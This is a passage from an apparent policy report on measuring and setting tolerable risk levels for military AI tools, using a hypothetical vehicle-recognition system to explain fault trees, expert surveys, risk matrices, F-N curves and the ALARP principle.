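The army could try something similar by recording the score its tool gives "troop carrier" for each bus in the test images. A bus that scored just below the threshold for a flag would be a near miss. But nobody knows whether these scores would follow the same straight line, so the army would first have to check that a forecast based on a tenth of its images matched the results for the rest.

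### Predicting where a system will fail

Two cyber agents could each succeed in 90% of their attempts at 100 defensive tasks, even if one always fails at the same ten tasks and the other can do every task but fails at random in one attempt out of ten. Repeating each task several times would reveal the difference. The erratic agent has only a 43% chance of succeeding at a given task eight times in a row, while the consistent agent succeeds either every time or never, depending on the task.

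If an agent always fails the same ten tasks, a commander who knows which tasks to withhold should prefer it to an agent that fails erratically. Without that knowledge, the commander may be better off with the erratic agent, because a second attempt will often succeed. Consistency is therefore useful only if someone can identify the failures in advance, and it doesn't make an agent safe, since a consistent agent may do the same harmful thing every time.

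*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a formal account of how predictable AI systems are. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One has trouble on winding roads and another in fog. The failures of two more depend on a combination of fog and bends, and the last two fail in no obvious pattern. A dispatcher could use the weather forecast and a map to cancel trips on which any of the first four systems was likely to fail, but could do little better than guess for the last two.

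The definition concerns whether an outcome will be acceptable, such as a safe arrival, and leaves aside every turn of the wheel. Call the outcome V, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. A separate predictor looks at the task, the system and the user, and gives a probability that V will be 1. Unpredictability is then the average error of the best predictor available:

unpredictability = minimum over available predictors of E[S(forecast, V)]

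Here E means the average over the situations the system will encounter, and S is a penalty for a bad forecast. One common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a system succeeds at random 70% of the time. The best forecast is always 0.7, and its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Further study cannot reduce that figure, because the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

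In this definition, the "best predictor available" means the best predictor of a certain type, with a certain budget of data and computing power. The vehicle tool might therefore be quite predictable to a laboratory with months to study it but unpredictable to an analyst with two minutes per flag. An army should measure predictability with the information its own people will have at the time.

A system can also be predictable and useless. The published version of the work includes a hypothetical program that sorts complaints and always sends them to the wrong department, so anyone can predict with certainty that it will be wrong. A system therefore has to meet a minimum standard of performance as well as be predictable. The work combines these requirements in the "validity envelope", the largest set of conditions in which a system performs well enough and people can forecast its performance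 accurately enough.

The work argues that predictability should take priority over performance. The vehicle tool shows why this can be right. Suppose tool A makes 73 errors a year at random, and tool B makes 365, but only in snow. Tool B makes five times as many errors, but the army can avoid all of them by switching it off whenever there is snow, which loses 5% of its flags. Tool A's errors can't be avoided this way because nobody can say in advance which of its flags are wrong.

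Finding the envelope requires much more testing, however. If the army divided its 3,000 test flags equally among ten kinds of weather and terrain, it would have 300 for each, and the rule of three would give a bound of only 1 in 100. To restore the bound of 1 in 1,000 for every condition, it would need 30,000 flags. The enemy may also learn the envelope and move its vehicles in conditions outside it, such as snow.

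### Building the estimate from parts

Some industries require a level of safety that testing alone cannot establish. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), aviation rules can require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. Engineers instead break a rare accident down into more common events whose rates they can measure.

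A fault tree is a diagram of this kind that starts with the accident and works backwards through its possible causes. If several things must all go wrong, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If any one of several causes is enough, and each is rare, the engineer adds their probabilities. For the vehicle tool, a strike on a bus requires a wrong flag, a missed error and a decision to fire, so the engineer multiplies those probabilities. Snow, a worn lens or an enemy's paint could each cause the wrong flag, so the engineer adds those. An event tree works forwards from a first event, such as a false missile warning, to its possible consequences.

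Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier failures have already happened. For the analysts, this means using the rate at which they miss this tool's errors, in the conditions where it makes them, which may be much higher than their miss rate on ordinary images.

Probabilistic risk assessment combines such diagrams with estimates of severity and uncertainty. It gained prominence in the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely various sequences of events are to damage a reactor's core. Wisakanto and colleagues explain why it doesn't transfer easily to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up or model how often each fails, and combine the results, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like that. Its behaviour may also change when developers retrain it, and an advanced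 system may fail in ways that no diagram included.

This criticism applies more to the model than to the rest of the system. The vehicle tool's camera, data link, analysts and approval procedure can go into an ordinary fault tree. The model can go in as a single component, with a failure rate from testing. The tree's overall estimate will then be no more reliable than that rate, but the tree will still show where another safeguard would help most.

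Wisakanto and colleagues propose an adapted method for general-purpose AI and provide a workbook for applying it. Assessors start from a list of the system's features, such as its abilities, specialist knowledge and what it can affect, and ask what harm each could cause. They then trace the path from each feature to the harm, including how the harm might spread through society. They record their evidence and assumptions at each step. The workbook combines the results in a report card with an overall estimate of risk.

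Because data on rare failures is scarce, the method uses broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. The bound for the vehicle tool, 0.365 strikes a year, would fall in the band from 0.1 to 1. Reporting it to three decimal places would imply more precision than the data supports. But if the analysts missed 15% of errors instead of 5%, the bound would move up to the next band, so an assessor should report how easily an estimate could change bands.

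Wisakanto and colleagues also distinguish risks by whether assessors are aware of them and whether they understand them. A documented fault that testers can reproduce is both known and understood. Assessors can expect a sudden jump in a model's abilities without knowing what form it will take. Some risks are well understood in principle but missing from the tests, as snow was for the vehicle tool. For failures that nobody has imagined, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving a generous margin in the estimate. The size of this margin cannot be calculated, so it depends on a separate judgement about how strong the evidence is.

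### Asking experts

When neither tests nor diagrams produce an estimate, governments can ask experts for one. An Australian study and a larger international one show how this works and how useful the results are.

In an Australian study, 64 experts in AI, public policy, security and law judged how likely each of five threats was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it happened. Good Ancestors, the charity that ran the study, reports the results in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government.

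| Threat | Experts who thought moderate or worse harm likely | Experts who expected a high impact if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable AI agents | 71% | 48% |
| Misuse of models that anyone can download and modify | 52% | 67% |
| Agents that exceed their authority | 47% | 43% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% |

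"Likely" meant a probability of at least 55%, and "high impact" meant at least 41 deaths or a cost of A$200 million. The experts rated the threats they thought least likely as the most severe. Fifty-four percent of the experts said a loss of control would be catastrophic, with over 1,000 deaths or a cost above A$20 billion.

The percentages in the table are shares of experts, not probabilities. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article about the study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, gives the experts' estimates of the probability of harm within five years as 40–50% for dangerous capabilities and 10–20% for loss of control.

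The study used the British government's method for national risks, but its labels differ by one level from the British scale. "Moderate" meant 9 to 40 deaths, which Britain calls "limited". An event that killed no one could also qualify as moderate if it cost A$20 million. A single serious cyberattack on a company could cost that much, so a high estimate may not mean that deaths are likely.

According to the article, the experts expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or billions of dollars of damage a year if people did gain dangerous capabilities. The 40–50% probability covers all harm of at least the moderate level, some of it much smaller than this, so it shouldn't be read as the chance of 201 deaths. The sponsor, Good Ancestors, called for an Australian AI law and a national AI safety institute in the same submission. These aims are relevant, but they don't make the experts' answers wrong.

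The international study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

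MIT FutureTech, the research group that presents the data, says the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this once assuming that organisations would take no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they would take practical and cost-effective ones.

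The experts estimated that, without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Their average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With new measures, both averages fell to 12%, but the experts still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance.

There are good reasons not to read these startling numbers as frequencies. The format may have inflated them, because an expert with no idea who spread the points evenly would give catastrophe a 20% chance. This could help explain why even risks such as exposure to toxic content had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The definition of catastrophe also covers very different events. When Saeri and colleagues designed the scale, they found that some AI risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. At that rate, such a risk would reach half the financial threshold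 for catastrophe in five years, without causing anywhere near a million deaths.

The experts who responded may also have been more worried than their colleagues. Only 20% of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through other participants completed the survey, and other respondents nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. They cite forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Those estimates were for events that kill hundreds of millions of people, so they do not directly contradict the survey's figures. Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

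It would also be wrong to combine the 18 risks with the formula for repeated use, because the risks overlap and a single disaster could count under several of them. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the formula would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but that figure would hold only if all the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn readers not to infer one.

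MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, says that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is a reason to investigate these risks urgently, but it is weaker evidence that any particular system has exceeded a risk threshold, because the experts were judging the effects of AI on the whole world.

Such surveys can help a government decide which risks deserve money and attention, and which kinds of misuse to model in detail. But even the rankings are rough. The five most severe risks in the Delphi study scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. The estimated benefit of new measures is also vague, because the experts may have imagined different policies.

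Expert judgement is more useful when the question is narrow and someone can later check the answer. In the calculation for the vehicle tool, one missed error in ten led to a strike. The army could ask experienced targeting officers to estimate that figure separately, give their reasons, and revise their answers after reading one another's. It could then plant missed errors in exercises and count how many led to a simulated order to fire. After 50 trials, it could compare the measured rate with the officers' estimates to see whose judgement to trust on the next question.

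## Drawing the line between severity and likelihood

The army's assessors now have a severity (a strike that kills ten or more civilians) and an upper bound on its likelihood (0.365 strikes a year). All numbers for the vehicle tool are still illustrative. To decide whether it should accept the risk, the army also needs a rule that covers every combination of severity and likelihood.

Engineers write such rules in three main forms, and a system can pass under one form and fail under another. A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a risk level to each pairing of a severity band and a likelihood band. An F-N curve plots the highest tolerable yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. An expected-harm limit caps the average harm per year, which assessors calculate by multiplying the likelihood of each harm by its severity and adding the results.

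### The US military's risk matrix

The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E pairs its four severity categories with five levels of probability. The main text describes these levels in words. The numbers shown here come from an appendix, which is guidance only.

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
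| Probable: 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The matrix rates a catastrophic mishap at least Medium, however unlikely it is, unless engineers eliminate the hazard, and it rates a negligible one at most Medium, however often it happens. The risk level determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk, but no level rules out a system outright. The standard's thresholds are therefore the boundaries between levels.

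The "probable" and "occasional" bands each span a factor of ten, but "remote" spans a factor of a thousand. According to McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a committee chose the numbers. It had too few levels to continue in tenfold steps, so it skipped from one in 1,000 to one in a million. The one-in-a-million figure came from work on munitions and seemed too low to approach. The bands are therefore a convention and don't measure how much risk soldiers or civilians would tolerate.

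The appendix also lets a programme count mishaps per missile firing, per flight hour, per year or over the life of one item, as long as it documents its definitions. For the vehicle tool, the choice of unit changes the risk level. The bound of five in a million per flag is "remote", so the risk is Serious, but the same bound expressed as 31% a year is "frequent", so the risk is High. A rule such as "no High risks" therefore means little until someone specifies the unit.

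The labels can change too. A US Air Force supplement from May 2026 relabels the standard's "Serious" risks as "Medium" at one test complex. A commander who read "Medium" in a report from that complex could easily underestimate the risk.

### A grid for autonomous weapons

Blanchard and colleagues adapted a five-by-five grid to autonomous weapons:

| Severity | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
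|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The likelihood axis in the original has a percent sign, but Blanchard and colleagues define 1 as certain, so the lowest band runs up to a 20% chance. A serious harm therefore counts as a negligible risk at a 19% chance and a high risk at 21%, with no "low" rating in between.

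The grid's likelihoods also have no unit of time or use. If the chance of serious harm is 19% per mission, each mission would count as a negligible risk, yet a weapon that flies ten missions would have an 88% chance of causing serious harm at least once.

The problem comes from dividing the likelihood scale into equal parts. Many of the worst harms in national security have likelihoods far below 20%, so they all fall in the first column, where a chance of one in five million is grouped with one of nearly one in five. The military grid suits rare disasters better because its bands shrink by at least a factor of ten at each step. Blanchard and colleagues describe their grid as a starting point that needs refinement, and its levels as hypothetical.

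### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Better bands cannot remove every fault, because some come from the grid itself. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. Two hazards in the same cell get the same rating even if one is far worse. A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher.

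Cox then proposed three conditions that a matrix would need to meet to agree at least roughly with a calculation of risk as probability times severity. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains them with proofs. The conditions apply to a matrix with red cells for the highest risks, green cells for the lowest, and at least one colour in between.

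- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a risk that grows in both likelihood and severity cannot go from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** a cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in green cells. The reverse holds for green, and other cells get an intermediate colour.

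These conditions rule out most ways of colouring a grid. On a graph of likelihood against severity, combinations with the same product lie on a curve that slopes downwards. The edges of cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts through the cells. If a red cell shares an edge with a green one, the curve through the middle of that edge enters both cells. Some points in the green cell then lie above the curve and some points in the red cell lie below it, so some risks in the green cell are larger than some in the red one. This violates weak consistency, so red and green cells can never share an edge.

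Together, the three conditions require every cell in the lowest likelihood band or the lowest severity band to be green, and they allow no red in the next band on each axis. A three-by-three matrix with three colours can therefore have only one pattern, with one red cell where likelihood and severity are both highest, five green cells along the two low edges, and three yellow cells between them.

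The military grid meets weak consistency by the standard's financial criterion, because every High risk has an expected loss of at least $10,000 and every Low risk has one below $1,000. But it fails consistent colouring, because it rates a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $100,000 as Medium, even though the expected loss is a hundredth of a cent.

Meeting Cox's conditions would not make a grid safe. If the severity scale in the grid for autonomous weapons also ran evenly from 0 to 1, the conditions would turn its whole first column green, so a major harm with a 19% chance would drop from "low" to "negligible". The theorem also assumes that severity has a maximum, but the military's "catastrophic" category has no upper limit. The same cell can therefore cover both an improbable accident that wrecks a $10 million aircraft, for which green might be reasonable, and an improbable war, for which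 it would be reckless.

### How a matrix reverses two risks

The military grid can rank two risks in the wrong order even when the size and probability of each loss are known exactly. A $10 million loss with a one-in-a-million chance is catastrophic and remote, so it rates as Serious. A $9 million loss with a chance of 9 in 10,000 is critical and remote, so it rates as Medium. The expected losses are $10 and $8,100. The Medium risk is 810 times larger by this measure, but a programme that dealt with Serious risks first would spend its money on the smaller one.

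According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, risks within one cell vary by a factor of 100 when each band spans a factor of ten. The American cell for critical and remote mishaps spans a factor of 10,000, with expected losses from $1 to almost $10,000, mainly because the "remote" band is so wide.

Reversals can also occur because a matrix rates each event separately. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox, based on an older edition of the military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks get the highest frequency rating, but the first gets a lower severity rating because each spill is tiny. The first machine therefore rates Medium and the second High, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. A surveillance tool that wrongly flags a traveller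 every few minutes could get a low rating for the same reason.

Cox's most serious criticism is that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between low and high at 0.5, and that hazards follow the rule frequency = 0.75 − severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15, so its risk (severity times frequency) is 0.09. The matrix rates it medium because its severity is high. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and a larger risk of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low because neither value is high. Under this rule, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so ranking such pairs at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

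Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that this pattern is common in practice, because safety work makes the worst accidents rarer. They tested Cox's criticism on 12 infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), yet the infections that the matrix rated as medium did carry larger risks than those it rated as low. The researchers found a reversal of that order only after they added hypothetical infections that fitted the pattern in the data. Even without those additions, the low category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

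They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. Users with good records can take some reassurance from this. Blood services had estimates of how common most of the infections were among donors, but an army with a new AI system may have no comparable figures.

*Risk management*, from the oil industry's *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, reports that most of the published papers examined coloured their risk matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones.

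### Repairing the matrix or limiting its use

Blanchard and colleagues discuss two repairs. One replaces the sharp edges of bands with fuzzy sets, so that a value can belong partly to one band and partly to the next. A 19% likelihood might belong about half to the lowest band and half to the one above, so the rating would change gradually around 20% instead of jumping. However, someone still has to decide where each band starts to overlap the next, and fuzzy edges don't make up for placing a band badly.

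The other fix is to remove the bands and plot each risk on continuous scales of likelihood and severity, with a bar to show uncertainty. The vehicle tool's bar could run from 0.365 strikes a year, the bound if analysts miss 5% of the tool's errors, to 1.1, the bound if they miss 15%. Two risks no longer look identical just because they would have fallen in the same cell. Blanchard and colleagues note that it remains ambiguous which outcome of a failure assessors should plot.

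Krisper would give up risk matrices. He recommends estimating a plausible range for each input, running many simulations with values drawn from those ranges, and comparing the resulting curve of possible losses with the losses the organisation is willing to bear. This avoids the errors that come from sorting numbers into bands. Krisper acknowledges that the simulations still leave out any cause of failure the assessors forgot. For unpredictable systems, these omissions are often a larger problem than the errors from banding.

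The UK Ministry of Defence still recommends a risk matrix, but as a "coarse sift" early in a project to show which risks need closer study. It warns against using a matrix to check whether a system meets a numerical target. It also says a matrix should not be the only method for assessing complex or high-consequence issues, a category that covers most of the AI systems that worry governments.

Two of the ministry's reasons concern ways to get a better rating without making anything safer. The first is accident splitting. On the American grid, a catastrophic accident with a probability of 1.5 in 1,000 rates as High. If the assessors record it as two accidents with different causes, each with a probability of 0.75 in 1,000, both rate as Serious. The second is biased judgement, since experts who know where the boundaries are may choose estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers.

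### F-N curves

A curve prevents accident splitting because it adds up all the accidents above a given size. F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, so F(50) includes accidents that kill 50, 60 or 1,000. The usual limit has the form

F(N) = C/N^a

C, which sets the height of the line, is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent a sets how quickly the limit tightens as accidents get larger. With a = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, calls this risk neutral. With a = 2, such an accident must be a hundred times rarer, which expresses an aversion to losing many people at once.

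The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn guide to major chemical hazards, describes this as the only adopted British criterion for such accidents. The criterion gives one point on the line, and the guide assumes a = 1, so C is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01.

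The Dutch limit for hazardous installations uses C = 0.001 and a = 2. The table compares both with a hypothetical line that passes through the British point but uses a = 2.

| Deaths (N or more) | British point, a = 1 | British point, a = 2 | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
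| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in a billion |

Raising a from 1 to 2 makes the British limit 20 times stricter for accidents that kill 1,000 people but five times looser for those that kill ten. A government that wanted more protection against disasters without allowing more small accidents would have to lower C as well.

Neither country treats its line as an automatic ban. According to TU Delft, Dutch authorities must justify allowing a site whether or not it exceeds the line. The HSE guide told inspectors not to enforce reductions in a risk if the only concern was how many people might die together. The Netherlands also has a limit for individuals, because a risk that is small for a whole country may fall mostly on a few households. At homes near a new hazardous site, the yearly probability of death must not exceed one in a million.

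The British line allows the vehicle tool to cause at most 0.001 strikes a year that kill ten or more people. The upper bound on the tool's rate of such strikes is 365 times higher. The true rate may be lower, so the tool may be safe enough, but the army has not shown that it is. To show this by testing the tool alone, the army would need about 1.1 million correct flags in a row, which would take 15 years at 200 flags a day. The Dutch limit would require 100 times as many. Whether a limit for chemical plants suits a weapon in wartime is a separate question of risk tolerance.

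### Expected-harm limits

An expected-harm limit is simpler because it needs only one number. If pᵢ is the yearly frequency of outcome i and sᵢ is the number of people it kills, the rule is

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ ≤ L

where L is the highest tolerable average number of deaths a year.

An F-N line implies a limit on expected deaths per year. Expected deaths equal F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …, because an accident that kills three people counts once in each of the first three terms. Summed up to 1,000 deaths, the British line gives 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 deaths a year. At its upper bound, the vehicle tool would cause 0.365 strikes a year with at least ten deaths each, or at least 3.65 deaths a year, which is nearly 50 times the limit.

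The main argument for this form is that it saves the most lives for a given effort. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) discusses objections to judging systems by a line. One difficulty is that a system fails if its curve crosses the line at any point, however safe it is elsewhere. Suppose the only accident system A can have kills 50 people and happens once in 4,000 years. System A crosses the British line and fails, even though it causes an average of only 0.0125 deaths a year. System B stays just below the line up to 1,000 deaths and passes, but it causes about six times as many deaths. HSE came to prefer expected deaths in its guide because researchers had questioned building an aversion to large accidents into the mathematics.

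The main argument against the form is that an average can hide a catastrophe. TU Delft compares a system that kills one person with a probability of 1 in 100 a year with another that kills 100 people with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Both cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a rule that treats them differently:

E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ β × 100

Here N is the number of deaths in a year, E(N) is its average, and σ(N) is its standard deviation, which measures how far individual years depart from the average. The committee set k, the weight given to bad years, at 3. The factor β is larger for activities that people choose and benefit from. The left-hand side is about 0.3 for the first system and about 3 for the second, so the second counts as roughly ten times worse under the rule.

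This rule also helps with a problem that matters for software, namely how to divide a national limit among many installations. TU Delft gives the formula for each site's F-N line with a = 2:

C = (β × 100 / (k × √n))²

where n is the number of independent sites. With β = 0.03, k = 3 and n = 1,000, C comes to 0.001, the Dutch limit for hazardous installations. The square root is correct only if the sites fail independently, so that good luck at some offsets bad luck at others. A thousand copies of one AI system share the same faults. In the extreme case where all of them fail together, √n becomes n, and C falls to one in a million. Each copy would then have to meet a limit 1,000 times stricter than the one for an independent chemical plant.

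Expected harm also depends heavily on guesses about very rare events. Suppose one mistaken strike in 10,000 leads to a war that kills 100,000 people. At the tool's upper bound, such a war would happen about once in 27,000 years, yet it would add another 3.65 expected deaths a year, doubling the minimum total. If one mistaken strike in 1,000 led to such a war, it would add 36.5 a year. The army could not determine by testing which figure is right. The assessors should report the expected deaths from such events separately, so that an official can see how much of the total depends on a guess.

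### Limits for safeguards and aircraft

Engineers often set limits for a safeguard instead of the whole system, using safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often the safeguard may fail when it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West cite SILs as an example of the kind of threshold that military AI should meet.

| Level | Probability of failure when called on | Factor by which it reduces risk |
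|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | 10–100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1,000–10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 10,000–100,000 |

To meet the British line, the army must reduce the vehicle tool's upper bound by a factor of 365. It could add a check that stops a mistaken strike just before anyone fires. The check would have to fail no more than once in 365 times, or 0.27% of the time, which is within SIL 2. Analysts who miss 5% of wrong flags reach only SIL 1, and those who miss 15% do not reach SIL 1.

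Testing the final check would be far easier than testing the tool. By the rule of three, about 1,100 simulated mistaken strikes without a failure would be enough, compared with 1.1 million correct flags. But the simulations would have to include haze and any other common cause that could make the tool, the analysts and the check fail together.

The right unit depends on how often a safeguard has to act. HSE's *Control systems* uses the probability of failure on demand for safeguards that must act no more than once a year, and failures per hour for those that act more often or continuously. At the upper bound, the final check would have to stop a mistaken strike about once every 2.7 years, so probability of failure on demand fits. A filter that screened all 200 flags a day would need a limit on failures per hour.

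Aviation's limit is also set per hour, at one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If the vehicle tool ran around the clock, the British limit of 0.001 strikes a year would equal about one strike in nine million hours. The aviation limit is more than 100 times stricter, although a crash and a mistaken strike can kill similar numbers of people.

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports a discussion at the AI Action Summit between AI developers, governments and experts from the nuclear and aviation industries. Participants doubted that such precise limits could carry over to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. These models are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They also have so many uses that their potential risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing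 limits for it.

This reply shows that people can set a limit before they have much experience of a technology, but not that they can tell whether a system meets it. Telling whether a system meets the limit is harder for a neural network than for a reactor built from parts with known failure rates.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this difficulty is no reason to relax the standard for military systems. They say officials should first decide what risk is tolerable, and developers should then provide evidence that a system meets that limit for a specific use. They point out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not aircraft in general. Their approach would keep some useful systems out of service because nobody could prove them safe. That may be reasonable for a weapon that could kill many people, but it is harder to justify for a tool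 that schedules truck repairs.

The objection that AI has too many uses applies much less to the vehicle tool, which has one job and could cause only a few kinds of serious harm. Staff at a military headquarters, however, might use a language model both to plan fuel deliveries and to summarise intelligence on possible targets. The army would need a separate limit and separate evidence for each use, and it would have to prevent any use that had not been assessed.

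## Deciding how much risk is tolerable, and who decides

An army could set its risk threshold a thousand times higher or lower than the British line for chemical accidents, and the mathematics would still work. The right threshold depends on how much harm people will accept in return for the benefits. British safety regulators have long used the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") to decide this.

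### The three regions of ALARP

ALARP divides risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, nobody may run the risk outside exceptional circumstances, whatever the benefit. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is so low that regulators usually ask for no further work. In the tolerable region between them, people put up with the risk for its benefit, but only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE set out these regions in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

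That document also proposed approximate limits on a person's yearly risk of death, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) restated them. A risk above 1 in 1,000 is generally unacceptable for workers, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for the public. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both.

The test for the middle region comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner could leave out a safeguard only if the money, time and trouble it required were grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert.

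Suppose a safeguard in a munitions factory would prevent one death every ten years, and the company values preventing a death at £2 million (illustrative figures). The safeguard is worth £200,000 a year. If it costs £600,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the company must still install it unless a cost of three times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate.

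HSE has no formula for deciding when a ratio is gross, but tells its inspectors that the acceptable ratio should rise with the risk. Companies must meet the same standard regardless of their ability to pay. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one with the lowest residual risk, even if a slightly less safe option is much cheaper. HSE also wants the judgement to reflect that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, although it gave this aversion less weight in its guide to chemical hazards.

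### Adapting ALARP to people and machines

Taddeo and colleagues proposed in 2022 that governments adapt the ALARP principle, which requires risks to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable", to teams of people and AI systems. The UK Health and Safety Executive's rules for factories and mines show what would have to change.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects operators to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. This is fair to a factory owner, but it could excuse the failures that make AI hard to assess. To avoid this, an army would have to treat the possibility of surprising behaviour as foreseeable, and limit what the system can do even if nobody could describe the misbehaviour in advance.

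The army would also have to measure each safeguard's benefit with the system and its operators working together. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a year and its operators miss 10% of them, so ten get through. The army adds a warning light that catches half the errors. The operators, reassured by the light, check less carefully and miss 20% of the remaining 50, so ten errors still get through. An engineer who tested the light alone would conclude that it had halved the risk.

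In most of its judgements, HSE avoids such calculations by comparing what an operator does with established good practice. For new military AI there is little good practice to compare with, and HSE warns that even a universal practice may not be good enough. A defence ministry would therefore have to estimate the risks and benefits itself, because it couldn't justify its safeguards by pointing out that its allies use the same ones.

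The hardest change is that a safeguard in combat can also put lives at risk. A ten-minute check in a factory costs money, but the same check before an air strike might save a family inside the building while leaving a patrol under fire for ten more minutes. The gross-disproportion test deliberately favours safety, but here both choices endanger people, so the army must first decide whose safety the test should favour.

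### Soldiers, civilians and adversaries

In its document on nuclear risk, HSE wrote that other industries need not use precisely the same limits, because some risks are more readily acceptable than others. War differs from any industry because armies buy weapons to kill, and because the people at risk have very different relationships to the weapon.

Soldiers are most like workers, for whom HSE tolerates ten times as much risk as for the public. Civilians near the fighting are more like the public, except that they often live under a different government from the one that chose the weapon. Enemy combatants are lawful targets unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. If assessors counted the deaths of lawful targets as harm, they would rate a weapon as safer for failing to hit them.

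Suppose drone attacks on an air base kill 12 soldiers a year, and an AI-controlled gun would reduce this to two but might also shoot down light aircraft, killing up to one civilian a year on average. Judged only by total deaths, the decision looks easy, because they would fall from 12 a year to at most three.

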